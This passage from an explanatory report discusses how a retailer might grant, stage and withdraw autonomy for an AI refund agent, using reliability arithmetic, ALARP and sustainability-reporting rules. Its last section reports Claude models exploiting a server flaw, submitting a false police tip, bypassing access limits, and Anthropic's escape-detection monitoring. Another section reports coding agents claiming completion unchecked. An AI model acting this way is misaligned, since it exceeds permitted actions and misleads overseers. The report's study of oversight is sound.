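Littlewood and Strigini showed that confidence in a very reliable system has to come mostly from what people know before they test it. A short calculation shows how much. Suppose the assessor's belief that the gateway has no flaw that would allow a faulty bulk run is θ. If there is a flaw, let x be the chance that a year passes without it causing a fault. After one clean year, the chance of a fault in the next year is:

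(1 − θ) × x × (1 − x) / (θ + (1 − θ) × x)

Nobody knows x, the flaw's frequency, but the assessor can use the value that gives the highest chance of a fault next year. A flaw that strikes every week would already have caused a fault, and one that strikes every 10,000 years adds little to next year's risk. With θ at 90%, the worst case is a flaw that strikes about once every 17 months, which gives a 2.6% chance of a fault next year.

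| Belief that there is no flaw | Highest chance of a fault next year, after one clean year | The same, after ten clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 0.37% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.04% |

To reduce the chance to the engineers' figure of once in 1,000 years, the assessor needs a belief of about 99.6% with one clean year, or about 97% with ten. The calculation assumes that the gateway and the conditions around it stay the same, which is more plausible for a short program than for an AI agent.

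Design evidence can raise the belief. Suppose the assessor starts at 90%, and a specialist who would find 80% of such flaws searches the code and finds none. The belief rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20), or 97.8%. If a second, equally good specialist also finds no flaws, and the two specialists' misses are independent, the belief rises to 99.6%. But if the second specialist uses the same methods and misses the same flaws, the belief stays at 97.8% and the highest chance of a fault next year is still about 0.6%.

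The 90% and the 80% are judgements, so the result is no more certain than they are. DeepMind's reviewers also considered how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They published only verbal ratings such as "weak confirmation" because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who did this found that the process improved their understanding but the ratings were not directly useful. The calculation is most useful for working out how sure someone would need to be to accept a grant. If they would need to be 99.6% sure that the design has no flaw, the manager can ask the engineers whether they are that sure, and why.

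### Ranking by severity before likelihood

European sustainability reporting rules, which already use impact materiality, offer a way to set priorities without reliable probabilities. Under EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), a company assesses a possible harm by combining its severity and likelihood, except that the severity of a possible harm to human rights "takes precedence over its likelihood".

The severity of a harm depends on how serious it is, how widespread it is, and how far anyone could restore the people affected to their earlier state. Any one of these can make a harm severe. Leaking one customer's address to a violent former partner may cost the retailer nothing, but it could be more severe than thousands of wrong refunds because nobody can undo it.

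This is the current wording. The European Commission adopted the revised standards in July 2026. XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that they came into force on November 10 and apply to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2027, though companies already subject to the reporting rules can use them a year early.

The standard also restricts which safeguards a company can count when it assesses a possible harm. Each safeguard must already be in place, and the company must be able to reasonably assume that it works. A retailer that plans to build the gateway in June cannot count it in an assessment made in March.

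Likelihood still affects which harms get ranked, because companies don't have to assess every possible harm and should focus on areas where material ones are likely to arise. This keeps the list manageable, but a company could leave out the rarest disasters before ranking them. The standard also governs only what companies report, not what they do. The retailer can use a severity-first list to see that it should deal with the address leak and the bulk run before the refund errors, but not to judge when it has done enough.

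### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to keep adding precautions until risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, quotes the 1949 judgment that defined the test. Under that test, the owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of avoiding it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

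This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, because a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* also deducts any savings to the company from the cost. If the gateway costs $14,000 a year to run and saves $4,000 in duplicate payments, the net cost is $10,000.

The test still requires a probability, but for cheap precautions a very rough estimate is enough. At $10,000 a year, a gateway that prevents a $40 million loss is worth its cost unless the fault is rarer than once in 4,000 years. Under gross disproportion, the fault would have to be rarer still to justify leaving the gateway out. The engineers can be wrong by a factor of four without changing the decision. The decision is harder for a team that checks every payment around the clock for $400,000 a year. The team costs ten times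 what it saves on average if the fault happens once in 1,000 years, but it breaks even if the fault happens once in 100 years.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that ALARP eases a problem in assessing advanced AI, where even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite. ALARP changes the question from whether the risk is acceptable to whether another precaution is worth taking. But it doesn't remove the infinity. If the loss really were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate for a precaution that reduced its chance at all.

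*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* warns that ALARP can be too strict, too lax or both. It can require a company to keep reducing a risk that is already acceptable, because further reduction is practicable. A new technology may also meet the standard while its risk is still higher than people accept, because there is no practicable way to reduce it enough. If the retailer could still lose $40 million after taking every reasonable precaution, it hasn't shown that it should go ahead.

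### Refusing

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that no one should build agents that can write and run new code beyond predefined constraints, which is how they define full autonomy. To compare full autonomy with lower levels, they reviewed AI agent products and research and examined how giving up control affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety.

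Mitchell and colleagues found that as agents gain autonomy, some benefits grow, such as how much they can help their users, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy. The step to full autonomy matters most for security. At lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can run, so they can block dangerous actions such as contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create breaches the developers never foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit, and they prefer agents that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake only when they compared different warning systems.

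Whether the argument applies depends on how the paper defines "fully autonomous". The refund agent uses a fixed set of tools, so it isn't fully autonomous and the argument doesn't rule out the grant. The paper is ambiguous about coding agents. Its summary of the levels counts any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include products that programmers use every day. The main text adds the condition "beyond predefined constraints", which could exclude an agent confined to an isolated environment. If it does, the argument is close to a demand for limits that the agent can't override.

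Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, object to AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They reject any time limit on a ban because some of their arguments don't depend on the state of the technology. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the milder claim that full autonomy is premature for agents built on language models in complex real-world settings. The difference matters when refusing an agent more autonomy, because a provisional refusal should specify the evidence that would reverse it.

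#### The costs of precaution

Mitchell and colleagues argue that even very advanced AI should remain under some human control. This is their reply to supporters of full autonomy, who hope it will help people understand human intelligence, offset human errors or solve problems such as hunger.

A more general objection to any refusal based on what might happen is that refusing carries risks too. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle, which calls for regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely, "leads in no direction at all", because doing nothing also creates risks and the principle forbids that too. For example, if an operator refuses to let an agent shut down a chemical plant in an emergency, a tired human may do it too late. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) similarly warns that too much pessimism about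 complex models blocks useful advances, while too much optimism makes catastrophic failures more likely.

This objection is weaker against Mitchell and colleagues' proposal than against a blanket ban, because they compare full autonomy with a specific alternative that keeps many of its benefits. The objection would be stronger if people found tasks that only fully autonomous agents could do well.

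The other objection is that the rule B / (B + L) could forbid anything if the possible harm is large enough. The acceptable probability of disaster approaches zero as the loss L grows, and nobody can show that the probability is zero, even for an agent that sorts email. Someone could therefore block the agent by imagining a way for sorting email to lead to human extinction. The same rule could also forbid blocking it, if someone else imagined that the agent would have prevented an extinction.

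A better theory of risk would not solve this, because every such theory has an unpalatable consequence, as Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose someone can trade a guaranteed benefit for a far larger but slightly less likely one, then make another trade like it, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after enough of them the person has almost no chance of getting anything. A theory is reckless if it implies that every trade is worth making, because the person then gives up a sure thing for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. It is timid if it implies that the person should stop at some point, because they then turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

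Ignoring every risk below one in a million is a kind of timidity. The rule is workable, but a careless manager could divide one large risk among thousands of grants of autonomy and ignore all of them. Under Srivastava's framework, an organisation describes a severe but plausible scenario and judges whether it could withstand it, without setting a probability. People will disagree about what is plausible, but they can at least discuss the steps that lead to the harm. The bulk run easily qualifies, since the credentials exist and one wrong instruction would be enough. The route from sorted email to extinction doesn't qualify unless somebody can describe the steps in between.

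Without a gateway, the retailer should refuse to let the agent use those credentials unsupervised. Granting access would save $90,000 over three months but could lose $40 million, so the highest acceptable chance of a faulty run in that period is about 0.22%. The engineers' guess of once in 1,000 years implies a chance of 0.025%, well below the limit. But once in 100 years would imply 0.25%, which is above it, and the retailer has no evidence to show which rate is closer to the truth. Weighing savings against losses this way also assumes that the retailer could survive the loss, and it couldn't.

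The retailer can withhold only the payment credentials, since their misuse could ruin it. The agent can still read complaints and decide which refunds to pay, while a clerk enters the payments in batches after checking the total and the number of recipients. The retailer gives up part of the $90,000 under this arrangement.

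## Granting autonomy in stages and withdrawing it

The manager now has to use the assessor's findings to choose among four sensible options. Different parts of the same agent's work can call for different options.

| Decision | When it fits | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The evidence supports every claim the decision relies on | Sorting complaints into folders, where a bad month costs a few thousand dollars |
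| Grant with conditions | Some evidence is missing, but tested limits keep the possible harm small | Paying refunds of up to $50 for one month, through the gateway |
| Test further | A new result could change the decision and is worth its cost | Paying refunds when the assessor has judged damage only from photos, which leaves a 39% chance that the agent is unsafe |
| Refuse | A failure could be ruinous and no tested safeguard prevents it | Using the bulk-payment credentials unsupervised |

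Inspecting returned goods could cut that 39% to 9%, well below the retailer's 25% limit, so the inspection should come before the decision.

### The decision record

Whatever the manager chooses should go into a short written record. For a first grant, it might look like this.

| Entry | What the retailer writes down |
|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The finance director, by name; neither the agent's manager nor the assessor can sign |
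| Permission | Refunds of up to $50 on the retailer's own orders, through the gateway |
| Evidence | The refund sample, the gateway tests and the inspection of returned goods, each with its date and the configuration tested |
| Open question | Whether fraud will rise once claimants know that no clerk is checking |
| End date | March 31 |
| Triggers | Events that return approval to the clerks, such as two wrong payments among the last 200 checked |
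| Withdrawal | Any duty manager can stop the agent at once; only the finance director can restart it |

The triggers for stopping the agent have to be in the record before March 1, because once the agent is saving money, a manager who sees two wrong payments can easily find a reason to wait for a third. Stopping the agent is deliberately easier than restarting it, because a needless stop takes up only some of the clerks' time.

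An end date is useful only if it is enforced. Under R-BED, Srivastava's framework for these decisions, an expired authorisation no longer permits anything. The retailer can build this rule into the gateway, so that from midnight on March 31 every refund would need a clerk's approval unless the finance director had signed a new grant.

Under R-BED, the assessor also marks each claim as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable, and an unresolved claim never counts as safe. If the claim concerns a severe or irreversible harm, full deployment has to wait, and a restricted grant is possible only if a tested safeguard outside the model prevents that harm. A manager can make an exception by recording a reason, a name and an expiry date, but the claim stays unresolved.

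Srivastava illustrates this with an invented refund agent. Testers force it to attempt 25 refunds above its limit, and none goes through. The failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the 10% maximum chosen beforehand, so the claim that the system blocks such refunds is unresolved. The company then adds an independent check on the payment server, and an independent reviewer forces 60 more attempts. Again none goes through. The failure rate could now be no higher than 6.0%, which supports the claim.

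The agent still gets only a 30-day pilot on 5% of complaints, because the company has also claimed that no unauthorised refund will ever go through and has no evidence for this from realistic use. No sample can prove that the rate is zero, and the example leaves open what evidence would be enough. A company that applied the rule literally might never get beyond the pilot.

### Why evidence ages

A grant of autonomy covers future payments, unlike an audit opinion on last year's accounts. The model and customers' behavior may change, so February's test results become a weaker guide over time.

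Under the retailer's original claim, the grant ended as soon as anything in the configuration changed. This is safe, but even correcting a typo in the agent's instructions would stop the agent working. R-BED is more proportionate because it attaches to each piece of evidence a date, a review date, the exact configuration tested and a list of the components the evidence depends on. The effect of a change then depends on its size and on how much the changed component matters to that evidence.

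| Importance of the component | Tiny change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Void |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a retest can support the existing grant until a deadline, but it can't support a wider grant. If the evidence is void, the claim becomes unresolved again. The rules might apply to the refund agent as follows.

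| Change | Sample of refund decisions | Gateway tests |
|---|---|---|
| The provider releases a new generation of the model | Void | Review |
| The provider makes a minor update to the model | Retest | No effect |
| Engineers add a small feature to the gateway | No effect | Retest |
| The retailer accepts returns for 60 days instead of 30 | Retest | No effect |

The gateway tests need a review after a major model change because a more capable model might find a way round the gateway. An engineer could easily forget this and list only the gateway's own code as a dependency. R-BED checks only the listed dependencies, so the tests would then appear unaffected.

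Somebody also has to judge the size of each change, and rewording one instruction can alter an agent's behaviour a great deal. Small changes also add up. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules don't cover this and suggests that each organisation set its own limit. Fraudsters may also change tactics without the retailer knowing, so it needs end dates and continued sampling even if nobody has changed the configuration.

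Srivastava says nobody has tested any of this empirically. The refund example uses invented figures, and its software only reproduces the arithmetic. Srivastava proposes seven studies, including one on whether trained reviewers would agree about the status of a claim, but has run none of them. The rules are a sensible checklist, but a company could follow all of them and still approve an unsafe agent if its tests were poor.

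### Evidence requirements for coding agents

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes evidence requirements for five levels of autonomy in software work. These levels describe what the agent may do, whereas the AI Assurance Levels describe how closely an auditor can look.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest code | None |
| 1 | Edit files with human approval | A log of which edits succeeded; a report to the person on how often edits go unchecked |
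| 2 | Hand back finished edits without approval of each step | A check, or a warning flag, for every claim that work is complete; no passwords in the log |
| 3 | Run several sessions that build on each other's work | A record of which file versions each session used; checks behind at least 95% of completion claims |
| 4 | Merge and release code within a set policy | A signed history for each file; independent tests of finished tasks; a log that others can replay |

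An agent would earn a level of autonomy for one class of tasks at a time. It would lose that level automatically if a measure crossed its threshold, for example because a model upgrade made the agent check its work less carefully.

The levels, the requirements and the automatic demotion are only proposals. Khan and Kumar K S tested only a program that logs the work of coding agents, using 45 real sessions from one developer. They estimate that 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%) ended with no check after the last edit. Of the 322 to-do items the agent marked as complete after editing, 136 (42%) had a check between the edit and the completion, whereas Level 3 would require 95%.

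These results are a good reason to check an agent's claims that it has finished, but they don't show that the proposed levels would make granting autonomy safer. The program records that a check ran, not whether the code passed. The developer may also have tested some of the code outside the agent, where the program couldn't record those tests.

Whether an agent is automatically demoted also depends on the measurement software. The program's first version classified 42% of the editing episodes as unchecked, while its fourth version classified 25% as unchecked from the same sessions. With a threshold of 30%, only the first version's result would have led to demotion.

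When Khan and Kumar K S altered one entry in the log, the program detected the change. But in 16 of the 45 sessions, the raw records that fed the log contained strings resembling passwords or access keys. The retailer will need similar records to know when to withdraw a grant, and it should protect them because they will contain customers' addresses.

### The refund agent in three stages

Anthropic released Claude Code's automated review to one group of customers after another. The retailer can instead expand its agent's autonomy by amount and product, starting with a $50 limit in March, raising it to $200 in April and May, and adding electronics from June.

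Suppose 70,000 of the 100,000 monthly refunds are for $50 or less and average $25. They total $1.75 million, or 35% of the money refunded. If the savings are proportional to the number of refunds, starting with only these gives up about $9,000 of March's $30,000 in savings but reduces the money at risk that month by nearly two-thirds.

| | Up to $50 | Up to $200 | Electronics, up to $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
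| Period | March | April and May | June to August |
| Fresh evidence required | No more than three wrong payments in a sample of 1,550; gateway tests; a drill in which staff cut the agent off | No more than one wrong proposal among 473 that the agent made in March for larger refunds; gateway tests at the new limit | A new list of possible harms; a sample of electronics claims that the agent handled while specialists approved each payment |
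| Continued sampling | Ten payments a day | Ten payments a day | Ten payments a day from each product range |
| Approval returns to the clerks if | Two of the last 200 checked payments are wrong | The same happens, or claims just under $200 suddenly increase | The same happens, or the agent fails to pass on a safety complaint |

The first sample covers refunds of up to $200, because it was drawn by dollar and so about 65% of it falls on refunds above $50. The assessor then checks March's 473 proposals to see whether anything has changed. If no more than one is wrong, the assessor can be 95% confident that the error rate on larger refunds is still below 1%.

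The daily checks limit the damage from fraudsters who wait for approval before they attack. If an attack sends 2% of the money out in wrong payments, the checkers will find a second wrong payment after about ten days on average. By then the retailer will have lost about $12,000 at the $50 stage or $33,000 at the $200 stage. The same attack could cost $235,000 over the first three months if nobody checked. An agent with a 0.1% error rate would set off the trigger by chance about once in 21 months.

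These figures assume that the checkers can recognise a wrong payment, so some of the checks should include inspecting the returned item. The checks cost about $59,000 in total in the first three months, out of the $81,000 that a safe agent would save under the staged plan. More than half of the $59,000 is for the first sample, which the retailer won't have to repeat unless a change voids it, so staging makes most sense if the retailer expects to renew the grant.

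Approval can return to the clerks only if the retailer still has them. If it moved four of its five clerks to other work in April, the remaining clerk would have to approve 100,000 refunds a month. The retailer could keep trained staff in reserve or accept that customers will wait, but it should decide which in advance and rehearse that plan in the drill.

#### What a clean stage leaves untested

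March's payments provide almost no evidence about the $200 stage, because the $50 cap made a $180 mistake impossible. March does show whether the gateway, the daily checks and the cut-off procedure work, and how claimants behave when no clerk checks small refunds. But claimants may behave differently at the higher cap. To steal $10,000, a fraud ring needs 200 false claims at $50 but only 50 at $200, so it may not try until April.

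Refunds for electronics can involve a kind of harm that refunds for vases would not reveal. Suppose a customer writes that a charger caught fire, and the agent pays the refund without telling anyone. The payment is correct, so the assessor counts it as a success in the sample, but other customers keep using the same model of charger. The assessor therefore has to list the possible harms again and draw a new sample before this stage.

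A wider range also leaves less room under the money limit. If electronics refunds come to $2.4 million a month, tolerating errors of 0.5% adds $12,000 to the $25,000 already allowed. The total is then $37,000, which is $13,000 below the point where wrong payments become material. To keep the total at $25,000, the retailer would have to lower the tolerable rate to 0.34% for both ranges, which would raise the zero-failure sample from 598 payments to 886.

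### How Anthropic withdrew internet access

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
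- using link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic said that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but didn't rule out submitting forms. A browser that could read pages but not submit anything would have prevented the tip.

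The tip did no damage because the site marked it as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. That was 81 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) says that Anthropic found the problems during a review of its models' activity that began in July.

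Such reviews can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

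Anthropic can now withdraw access automatically in some situations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But the model that sent the police tip was supposed to be on the web, so its internet access would not have looked unexpected.

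By October 9, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those that had caused no trouble. It plans to restore access once it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". A suspension this broad makes sense when a company doubts its monitoring, because other evaluations could have the same problem unnoticed. The suspension doesn't cover Anthropic's internal use of Claude outside evaluations, though the report describes unintended actions there too.

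If the retailer took 81 days to notice a fault, its three-month grant of autonomy would be almost over. After any withdrawal, the retailer should require proof that the monitoring works, as Anthropic does, preferably with a numerical threshold. For example, the finance director could refuse to restart the agent until the daily checkers have caught at least 19 of 20 wrong refunds planted among their cases.
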